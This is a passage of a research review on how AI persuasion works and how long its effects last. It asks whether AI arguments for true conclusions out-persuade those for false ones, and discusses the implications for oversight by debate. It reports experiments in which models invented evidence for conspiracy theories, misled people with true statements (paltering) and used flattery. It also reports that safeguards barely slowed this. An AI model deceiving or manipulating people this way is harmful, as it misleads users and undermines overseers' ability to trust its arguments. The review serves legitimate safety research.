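After one to two months, people kept 34% to 42% of the change in their political views (on the main measures) and 49% to about 100% of the change in their beliefs about facts. These ranges don't overlap, but they rest on five studies, and the top of the second range comes from a single experiment by Costello and colleagues. Without that experiment, the gap is between roughly two-fifths and roughly half, and differences in method could account for much of it. No experiment in the table randomly assigned people to discuss either a fact or a policy and then compared how long the changes lasted.

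If the difference is real, it could be because people can check facts. Someone who looks up a myth a week later will usually find that the AI was right, whereas someone who looks into a policy will find decent arguments on both sides. If this explanation is right, the corrections that are easiest to check should last longest. It takes seconds to find out that people use more than 10% of their brains, and much longer to work through the evidence on an assassination. Yet the psychology corrections lost nearly half their effect relative to the control group, while the conspiracy corrections lost none that the researchers could detect. Checking could still be the explanation if people in the psychology control group looked up the myths themselves, because that would also shrink the gap between the groups.

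The AI systems also had stronger evidence when they argued against conspiracy theories. A model arguing that a baseless theory is false has most of the evidence on its side, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims sampled from the conspiracy conversations as true. A model arguing for one side of a policy dispute may be just as fluent but have a weaker case, and people may later hear a good reply to it. Costello and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that people took in the evidence and thought seriously about it. But strong evidence alone doesn't stop the effect from fading. The textbook passages on psychology were also accurate, but their advantage over the neutral chat fell from 26.8 points to 11.9 in two months. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to vary the strength of the evidence while keeping the topic the same.

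The participants also differed, since the conspiracy and misconception studies enrolled only believers, whose average rating was typically above 80, while the policy studies took people with a range of views. Regression to the mean can't explain why the believers' changes lasted longer, because it lowers the control group's ratings and makes the effect appear to fade more. Believers may, however, have been hearing a detailed answer to their own reasons for the first time. One participant who had asked about the Illuminati wrote that this was "the very first time" a response had made logical sense. Many British adults, by contrast, have already heard both sides of the big policy arguments. A fairer comparison would look only at people who began firmly opposed to a policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of initial opponents supported the policy right after talking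 with an AI system. The share of those people who still supported it months later would be the closest counterpart to the conspiracy result.

How long a belief change lasts may also depend on what people hear between the two surveys. People whom an AI system nudged towards Harris or Trump were in the middle of a presidential campaign, with both sides trying to win them over, whereas few people get daily messages about the Moon landings. If opposing messages reverse the changes, then changes on rarely discussed topics should last, even when the topics are matters of policy. Legal kidney sales are such a topic, and the estimate at 18 weeks is high, at around 60% of the immediate effect, but it is too imprecise to be strong evidence. Antisemitic conspiracy theories circulate widely, and belief in them seemed to recover more than belief in conspiracy theories generally. This also fits the explanation,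 although the two studies measured retention differently.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a judge in a debate. The judge who decided why Pashkov sold the arms had no earlier belief to return to, and nobody was going to campaign for the other answer. If persuasion fades because people hear opposing messages, that judge's belief should last. If persuasion lasts only when people can look up the answer or care enough to keep thinking about it, the judge's belief about a character in an obscure story could fade within weeks.

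## Why do some belief changes last and others fade?

Four explanations from older psychology research apply to AI persuasion. People may hold on to a new belief because they thought hard about the arguments for it. They may lose it because it rested mainly on how smoothly the text read. They may forget the reasons but still believe the conclusion. Or they may go back to friends and news sources that restore the old belief. All four could be right, but they lead to different predictions about whether belief in a true conclusion should outlast belief in a false one.

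### What the explanations predict

The best-known explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. By "elaboration" they mean thinking a message through by testing its arguments, looking for what it leaves out and comparing it with what one already knows. People who do this take what the model calls the central route to persuasion. People who lack the time, interest or knowledge take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. Either route can change someone's mind, but the model predicts that changes made by the central route last longer and better withstand later counterarguments. The judge who noticed that Pashkov's invoice turned up after the conversation the other side kept quoting was elaborating, whereas a judge who sided with whichever debater sounded more confident would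 have been following a cue.

In this model, truth helps a belief last only indirectly. Careful thought should expose weak arguments, so people who accept a false conclusion will more often have relied on cues, and should lose the belief sooner. But if someone examines an argument for a false conclusion as carefully as they can and finds no flaw, the model predicts that their belief will last as well as belief in a true conclusion. Researchers want scalable oversight for questions likely to produce such arguments.

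People tend to judge information as true when it is easy to take in, a quality called processing fluency. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read against the background. Language models write clear, well-organised prose whatever they are arguing for, so fluency should help false conclusions about as much as true ones. In both cases, the effect should fade once people no longer have the text in front of them. If arguments for true conclusions usually had evidence as well as style, and those for false conclusions had only style, belief in the false conclusions would fade faster.

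People often remember a claim after forgetting who made it or why they doubted it. This can produce a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. In a 1951 study, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to a trustworthy source for some and an untrustworthy one for others. The trustworthy sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Later researchers struggled to reproduce the sleeper effect, and found it mainly when people took in a message before learning why they should distrust it. Debates often follow this order, with one debater making a false claim and the other then rebutting it. If the judge forgets the rebuttal before the claim, belief in the false conclusion could grow.

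One explanation is that a new belief lasts if people's surroundings support it. A conversation with an AI system lasts a few minutes, after which people return to the friends, feeds and newspapers that helped form their old belief. Where those sources are accurate, true conclusions should be more likely to last. But if someone has just begun to doubt a conspiracy theory that all their friends believe, the doubt should be less likely to last.

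### What changes people's minds during the conversation

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand investigated why their conversations about conspiracy theories had worked so well. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, GPT-4 argued against the theory, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
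|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs rather than persuades | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Debate framing | 11.9 |
| Advance warning that the AI will try to persuade | 9.1 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly different from the standard one. In that version, GPT-4 still said the theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

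The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and tested whether reducing people's belief required a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's theory, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Measured against the unrelated chat, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

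These results count against fluency as the main cause of the immediate effect. GPT-4 writes smoothly with or without facts, so if fluency were the main cause, the version without facts should have done much better than it did. The results fit the elaboration model fairly well, because removing the evidence took away what people would have been thinking about. There is also some sign that people who like to weigh evidence changed their beliefs more. In the original conspiracy study, the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in "actively open-minded thinking", a questionnaire measure of willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. But people filled in that questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded might have made some of them describe themselves as more open-minded.

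The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect. Debate framing could have reduced the effect by up to about 3.6 points without the researchers detecting it. The researchers also only told people that they were debating the AI, and no second AI took the other side. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources and reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

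Facts may matter less when the aim is to change how people feel about a group. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of conversation. Among 554 people in the UK, correcting misconceptions about refugees raised support for helping them by 1.1 points more than a neutral chat did, which was not statistically significant. Putting people in a first-person story raised it by 9.7 points more than the neutral chat. In Kenya, factual correction had a detectable effect of 6.9 points, but the story had a larger effect of 12.6. A further UK experiment with a two-week follow-up found weaker effects that narrowly missed significance. The elaboration model's prediction is unclear here, since someone playing a part in a story may be thinking hard without weighing any arguments.

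*Just the Facts* explains why beliefs fell during the conversation. It can't explain why they stayed down for two months in the original study, because neither new experiment had a follow-up. Few studies of AI persuasion have tested what makes belief changes last. The experiment without facts would have been a good test of this if it had included a follow-up, because the elaboration model predicts that the 3.8-point fall should fade faster than the 10.9-point one.

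Sheen's study of kidney sales comes closest to a test of this kind, because it randomly assigned people to different styles of argument and followed them up. Sheen counts emotional appeals among the superficial cues whose effects should fade quickly, and emotional arguments were the only style without a significant effect after one week. But this is no real evidence that emotional persuasion fades faster, because the effect was small to begin with and shrank by a similar proportion to the effect of utilitarian arguments, which appealed to the overall good of society. The emotional effect fell from 0.23 to 0.17 standard deviations, a loss of about a quarter, and the utilitarian effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37, a loss of about a fifth.

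### Many claims, very quickly

The elaboration model makes a more specific prediction about how fast AI systems argue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI persuaders wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences explained the AI's advantage, the researchers limited some of the AI persuaders to messages about as short as the debaters' and delayed their replies by about as long.

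Restrictions that slowed the AI removed its advantage. Even after practising against the AI and studying its methods, debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version, but they tied with the slowed one. The restrictions also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the persuader understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

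Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between group averages, and other things varied along with the number of claims. The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching increased the debaters' count by 54%, but that was only 1.6 extra claims, for a total of between four and five per conversation. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12.

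There are two reasons to expect an effect produced this way to fade quickly. The first is that readers may not take the time to question each claim, since 37 claims in a conversation of six or seven exchanges means five or six per message. The second is that the number of claims can itself be a cue. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo reported that people with little personal stake in an issue were more persuaded when there were more arguments, even weak ones, while people with a larger stake responded to how good the arguments were. Someone who thinks "there must be something in this, look how much evidence there is" has taken the peripheral route. The researchers suggest this as one possible reason why more claims persuade. The others are that every claim adds a little, and that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.

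The follow-up did not support the elaboration model's prediction that the AI's effect would fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. After five to ten months, 14% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans' effect remained, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the AI's effect lasted better.

The prediction may have failed because fast messages don't rush the reader. The text stayed on the screen, and people had up to four minutes to reply before the conversation timed out, so they could take time to think. A long list of claims may also be more likely to include one that someone remembers months later. The human persuaders differed from the AI in many ways besides speed, including in what they chose to argue.

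Comparing the slowed AI with the ordinary one would be fairer, but the follow-up would have to come soon after the conversation. The ordinary AI's immediate effect was 13.9 points and the slowed AI's was about 9.7. If the slowed AI's effect were twice as durable, with 28% left after ten months instead of 14%, it would be 2.7 points by then, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary AI. That difference of less than a point is too small for a follow-up of this size to measure reliably. After a month, more of both effects would remain, so the same difference in durability would be much easier to detect.

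Whether true conclusions have an advantage over false ones depends largely on why arguments with more claims are more persuasive. If people weigh the claims, an argument for a false conclusion needs claims that hold up to scrutiny, but if people are mostly impressed by the number, it only needs a lot of them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that inaccurate claims also helped persuade people. This doesn't show that people weren't thinking, since someone who thinks carefully about a false statistic may still have no way of knowing that it's false.

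### Does talking make a change last longer than reading?

Sheen expected conversations to produce lasting change because people have to put their views into words and respond to objections, which is harder to do half-heartedly than reading. If so, a conversation should persuade more than a text, and its effect should last longer.

The evidence on immediate persuasion is mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration or on the role of teachers' political opinions in the classroom. Some people read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. The researchers expected motivational interviewing to work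 best, because people who find their own reasons to change have less cause to argue back, but it was often the least effective. Views moved by about 2.5 to 4 points overall. Direct argument in conversation did no better than the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, on the other hand, found that conversations moved people 41% more than a written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Those conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while Argyle and colleagues' participants spent at most a few minutes with the AI. A short exchange may not get people thinking, particularly if they are answering a paid survey and don't care much about the topic.

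Argyle and colleagues did not follow up with participants, so their results show only how far people's beliefs moved initially. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* followed up people who had either talked with an AI about a psychology myth or read a textbook-style passage. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after two months, and the researchers suggest fluency as one possible explanation. The AI's explanations may have felt clear and easy to accept without making people think any harder, so their extra effect wore off. People who had talked with the AI were also more confident that they understood the topic (76 out of 100, compared with 63 for those who had read the passage). This could be because the conversation felt clearer or because they really had understood more.

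But the conversation's lead over the passage hardly shrank. It grew from about 10 points to 12 in the first ten days, and most of it remained after two months. Fluency might still explain some of what both groups lost relative to the neutral chat. The researchers also suggest a simpler explanation, that the effect of any single session fades, however people receive the information.

A trial with parents gives more reason to doubt that conversation reliably makes persuasion last. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) tested whether a chatbot could make parents more willing to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. After 15 days, both a conversational chatbot and ordinary public health materials had raised parents' intentions compared with no message. After 45 days, only the materials still had a detectable effect, of 0.17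 standard deviations. This doesn't establish that the chatbot's effect faded faster, since the two effects may have been nearly the same size, and the materials may also have had better content. Participants rated the conversational chatbot as less effective than the materials, even though they found the trial's default chatbot more empathetic.

The most encouraging result for the elaboration model comes from *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, in which people reflected on their own thinking with an AI. The dialogue raised their intellectual humility, or readiness to admit that they might be wrong, and the increase was just as large two weeks later. Within the margin of error, however, the effect could have shrunk by about half or grown by half. Intellectual humility is a general trait, and changes in a trait may not last in the same way as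 changes in a specific belief, such as who sold some guns.

### Remembering the argument, distrusting the source, going home

If people keep conclusions but forget the reasons for them, how well they remember an argument should have little to do with whether they still accept its conclusion. In Sheen's second experiment, GPT-4o argued for legal kidney sales or for free trade. A week later, participants rated how vividly they remembered the chat and wrote down one of the arguments they had heard, which Sheen's team scored for accuracy. Accuracy had almost no correlation with attitude change (−0.01). Vividness had a correlation of 0.12, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in attitude change.

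The memory explanation predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence for that explanation. Sheen compared people's attitudes after a week with their attitudes before the chat, which doesn't separate how far their attitudes first moved from how much of that change lasted. People may also have found the chat more vivid because it had persuaded them. The result also doesn't contradict the elaboration model, which puts more weight on people's thoughts about an argument than on their memory of its wording. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people what they thought while reading and test whether those thoughts predicted their later beliefs.

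No AI study described here has found a sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence as people forget why they distrusted it, and most weren't designed to find one. The effect requires people to distrust the message at first. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, so there may have been little distrust to forget. But the AI's effect was about 2.1 points larger for each extra step on a seven-point scale of prior trust in AI. If distrustful people were holding back because of the source, some of them might have moved further once they had forgotten it. Costello and colleagues asked the same trust question in their original experiment and followed people up for two months, so their data could show whether the distrustful caught up.

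The evidence on social surroundings covers the first few minutes after the conversation but not the weeks that follow. Participants in the second *Just the Facts* experiment reported how many of the people close to them agreed with their conspiracy theory. The conversation was not detectably less effective for participants with more believers around them, and even the quarter with the most moved 7.3 points more than the control group. Having heard counterarguments before also made no detectable difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that conspiracy believers move so far because they are hearing the case against their theory for the first time.

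But friends and family can't do much to restore a belief while someone is alone at a computer with a chatbot. If social surroundings matter, people whose friends share the theory should later drift back towards it, while the others should not. The researchers asked about friends and family only in an experiment that measured belief on the day of the conversation.

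## Are people moved more by AI arguments for true conclusions?

When listeners are unsure of the answer, an AI system that is free to make things up is about as persuasive arguing for a false conclusion as for a true one. Researchers have found a truth advantage mainly when listeners already have the right answer and feel confident about it, or when the AI has to keep to accurate claims. Both findings concern immediate effects.

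A conclusion can be true even if the claims supporting it are false. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some participants argued for assigned answers to science questions. One defended a correct answer with the false claim that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". In the debate about "The Cool War", by contrast, the debater with the false answer quoted a genuine line from the story. People might therefore be good at resisting false conclusions but bad at spotting false claims, or the other way round.

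### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most direct comparison is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100, because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways. In the first three experiments, GPT-4o argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for a true conclusion.

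| Version of GPT-4o | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard, free to lie | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 4.0% | 5.9% |

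When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, the rise in belief when it argued for conspiracy theories did not differ significantly from the fall when it argued against them. Given the margins of error, arguing for the truth could still have had a larger effect, by up to about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the modified one.

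No group had a neutral conversation, because people in earlier studies had hardly changed their beliefs after one. The lack of such a control group matters more here than usual, because any general drift in ratings would inflate one effect and shrink the other. For example, if ratings would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the true effects in the first experiment would be 14.6 points up and 11.1 down, a small advantage for falsehood. Any drift was probably small, since these participants started near the middle of the scale, where little regression towards the mean would be expected.

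Very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. This may be because a good refutation can convince some people that a conspiracy theory is false, while a case for one mostly persuades people that it might be true. But the scale also made large falls easier. The average person started at about 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by that much.

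People liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and more informative, and they found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. They had picked theories they found partly believable, so the model was agreeing with them to some extent. A case for a conspiracy theory also probably contains more surprises than a case against one.

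After the ratings, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them. In a second conversation, an AI then rebutted the false claims one by one. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and 10% sure after the correction. On average, the correction in the first experiment lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

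The correction therefore more than undid the new beliefs, but it didn't lower belief as much as hearing only the case against the theory did. People who heard only the case against finished 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than people who heard the false case and then the correction. In the second experiment the gap was nearly 10 points. The false case may have had a lasting effect, or the correction may have lowered belief less because it dealt only with particular false claims, while the case against a theory attacked the whole of it.

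In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested a wider range of leading models that were free to lie. They still found no consistent truth advantage in what participants believed, although GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. They did find a truth advantage in what participants were willing to share. Hearing the case against a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while hearing the case for it had little effect.

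### What happens when the AI has to be accurate

In the third experiment, GPT-4o had to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. When it argued for one, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the resulting rise in belief shrank by about two-thirds. Its arguments for the true conclusion, that the theories were wrong, had relied much less on false claims and remained about as persuasive as before.

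Some of the truth advantage came from GPT-4o changing sides. An earlier version of the paper, covering the first three experiments, reports that the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often opened in favour of the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the researchers compared only theories that the model was willing to argue both ways, the truth advantage was 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1), about half the original gap. This matters for oversight by debate because a debater that switched sides would lose.

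Political arguments seem to depend less on false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a version of Llama 3.1 told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts and evidence. This was a weak test of lying, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the paper also found that, for a given total number of claims, more inaccurate claims weren't associated with more persuasion. A policy dispute usually offers plenty of accurate evidence for both sides, so a persuader has less need to invent any.

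Even so, more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers think the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making many more claims. If so, training a model to persuade could make it less truthful even when the falsehoods don't make it more persuasive.

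### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o could still increase belief in conspiracy theories when nearly everything it wrote was accurate. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, mentioning that the CIA gave people drugs without their knowledge in the 1950s could make it seem more likely that the government is spraying people from planes, although it is not evidence of spraying.

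*JANUS* (2026) is a benchmark for how language models distort accurate information to serve a goal. It draws on older research showing that people's judgments change with which facts a writer selects and emphasises, the order of the arguments, and how precise the numbers look, even when the underlying facts stay the same.

In the earlier version of the conspiracy paper, GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief even in the quarter of conversations in each experiment where its claims were most accurate. The increases were 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. This shows that an AI can argue persuasively for a false conclusion without making many false claims. It doesn't rule out that accuracy makes an AI less persuasive, because these conversations may have been about theories with more true material to draw on.

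When models can lie, they rarely rely on paltering (misleading people with true statements) alone. Of the 3,563 conversations Jones and colleagues examined, only 51 contained misleading statements but no false ones. Models may therefore palter mostly when they can't make things up. Paltering is also hard to detect or prevent. Human coders agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature of the conversations, and a fact-checker who takes claims one at a time will find nothing false. Michael and colleagues' software marked genuine quotations from the story, which could stop a debater from inventing a passage but not from quoting a real one out of context.

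### Questions with right answers

Jones and colleagues tested the truth advantage with 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half as big as it is on day ten. The answer is day nine, but day five can seem right.

Participants answered every question and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer.

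The first two experiments used GPT-4.5 with 123 and 128 students. The third, with 420 students, compared conversations to hints in which the AI named an answer but gave no reasons. The fourth compared GPT-5 with human advisers, with 263 American adults as listeners. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the adviser switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Listeners' average confidence beforehand | Adviser argued for the true answer | Adviser argued for the false answer |
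|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, last question | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, first question | About 93% | 88% | 54% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, first four questions, listeners not told the right answers | About 87% | 81% | 48% |
| 3: bare hint, same questions and rule | About 87% | 25% | 32% |
| 4: GPT-5, last question | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| 4: human adviser, last question | 90% | 65% | 33% |

Arguments for true conclusions had no advantage in the first experiment, where participants were very unsure about the last question, or on the last question of the second experiment, which was of the same sort. They had an advantage when people were confident. The third experiment is harder to interpret because each adviser was either right on all four questions or wrong on all four, and on the first question alone the gap between right and wrong advisers was only 65% to 59%.

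To get a clearer answer, Jones and colleagues combined all the cases in which the truth of the AI's answer was independent of its track record. There were 677 of these in which the AI and the listener disagreed. The AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones, and the gap depended on how sure the listener was. If p is the chance of persuading someone, the log-odds of persuasion are ln(p/(1 − p)). For each extra 10 points of confidence, the log-odds fell by 0.29 among listeners who had the right answer, but by only 0.10 among listeners who had the wrong one. The predicted success rates were:

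| Listener's confidence | Persuading someone who is wrong to accept the true answer | Persuading someone who is right to accept the false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Most of the truth advantage therefore comes from people who already have the right answer and are hard to talk out of it. Someone who is sure the answer is day nine has probably noticed that the starter doubles on the last day, and will find any argument for day five hard to believe. People who are sure of day five have only a hunch, which a good explanation can remove. This also fits the conspiracy experiments, whose participants were there because they were unsure.

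Confidence protects people only when they're right, and it is a poor guide to whether they are. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, though the researchers had chosen questions that people find difficult. The judge in the debate about "The Cool War" began at 50%, where these figures predict that a single adviser would be barely more persuasive when arguing for the truth. The figures don't show whether an opposing debater would change this.

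### Is it the truth that has the advantage?

Bare hints produced no truth advantage, so the advantage in conversation can't come only from true answers looking more plausible. The exchange itself seems to matter, perhaps because a listener can question the AI about weak points. One-way explanations may even favour falsehood. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested explanations of news headlines and trivia on about 1,200 Americans, and found the deceptive ones more convincing than the honest ones.

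Another possibility is that AI systems are bad at defending false answers. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which they had to defend a true one. GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day five. Excluding these conversations, the overall truth advantage in the combined data narrowly missed significance, although the effect of confidence became slightly stronger. But excluding them may be too strict, because a model may concede when the listener has found the flaw in its case.

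*Confirmation bias* (2025) found something similar when a model made its own mistakes instead of arguing for an assigned answer. People moved less towards the guess of GPT-3.5, an older model, when the guess was wrong. But in 20 of the 72 conversations where people got the right answer despite the model's wrong guess, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the conversation, so those people may have been following its advice.

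True conclusions may be losing this advantage. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused most concessions. But on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer.

Human advisers had a gap of 32 points between true and false answers, compared with 15 for GPT-5. The human gap was clearly significant, while GPT-5's narrowly missed significance. But the difference between the two gaps was not significant, so the experiment can't show that the truth helps human advisers more than it helps AI systems.

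Human advisers' greater success with true answers may reflect the difficulty of lying as much as the advantage of truth. When they argued for the answer they had originally chosen, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false, which isn't a significant difference. When they had to argue against their original choice, they succeeded 74% of the time if the answer they defended was true and 26% if it was false. They did worst when defending a false answer they had recognised as false. An AI system may not have this difficulty, or training could remove it.

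For the AI advisers, the true answer was generally also the one the model would have given if asked directly. A model might argue better for an answer because the model "believes" it rather than because it is true, and the experiments can't separate these effects. This is a problem for oversight, where the worry is that the model may be wrong or may have learned to mislead. It is somewhat reassuring that human advisers argued about as successfully for true answers they had originally got wrong (57%) as for ones they had got right (55%).

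### A quiz where people were paid to be right

Jones and colleagues didn't pay people for correct answers, and people might think harder if money were at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did pay participants for correct answers. Participants took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the others.

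People chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for that instead. For human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, the rates were 85% and 35%. These gaps overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Most of those who chose the right answer after Claude argued for it would have chosen it anyway.

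In two experiments, AI arguments for wrong answers changed people's quiz accuracy more than arguments for right answers did. Compared with taking the quiz alone, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude argued for right answers and fell by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. In the second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3, accuracy rose by 8.3 points and fell by 17.5.

Yet there was less room for improvement, because people working alone already got most questions right. In the first experiment they got 29.8% wrong, so Claude corrected

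12.2 / 29.8 ≈ 41%

of the answers that would have been wrong, and spoiled

15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 22%

of those that would have been right. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 34% and 23%. Measured like this, the truth had a clear advantage.

The shares show that people who would have been right are harder to move than people who would have been wrong, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. The changes in points show the effect on overall accuracy. If an AI argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, accuracy falls by about 1.5 points with Claude and 4.6 with DeepSeek. Despite the truth advantage, a supervisor who relied on a single adviser like this would do slightly worse than one with no adviser.

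The result for Claude is uncertain because two figures in the paper should match but don't. The paper reports that when Claude argued truthfully, 82.4% of answers were right but 88.6% followed its advice. If the 88.6% figure is correct, accuracy rose by about 18 points, slightly more than it fell when Claude argued deceptively.

### Do listeners notice false claims?

On political questions, people are hardly more moved by AI arguments for true conclusions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in people's views, and both made people feel they had learned a lot. Participants also rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", but the correlation between this rating and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the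 variation in suspicion.

A study of policy views can't measure whether people are moved more by arguments for true conclusions, but this one suggests why they may not be when they know too little about a subject to tell which claims are accurate. The accuracy rule in the conspiracy experiments could still work, because it changed what the AI would write and didn't rely on listeners to notice errors.

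On the questions with right answers, AI advisers used mathematics and general scientific principles more often when they argued for the true answer. But using them didn't predict success in persuading the listener, whereas flattery did. People who said they knew a lot about physics, probability or logic were no harder to persuade in those subjects. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, though they may have resisted true answers as well as false ones.

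### Learning whom to trust

Even if people can't judge a particular argument, they might learn which advisers are reliable. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants found out the right answer after each conversation. By the last question, an AI that had been right all four times persuaded 95% of people, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants did not find out the right answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

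The third experiment confirmed this by randomly assigning whether people learned the right answers along the way. On the last question, the AI now always argued against a correct answer that participants had given with great confidence. Among people who had learned the earlier answers, the reliable AI persuaded 67% and the unreliable one 21%. Among people who hadn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference.

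People were partly aware of the errors. In the second experiment, they thought the unreliable AI had been wrong more often than the reliable one. They had also resisted many of its false answers at the time. But they didn't carry that doubt into the next conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable. People who did find out the answers couldn't tell whether the AI was making mistakes or trying to mislead them, and rated the two explanations as about equally likely.

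People also trusted GPT-5 from the start. On the first question of the fourth experiment, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. A good record made GPT-5 more persuasive, but a bad result had a larger effect in the other direction. On the last question, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the record made little difference (51% and 45%).

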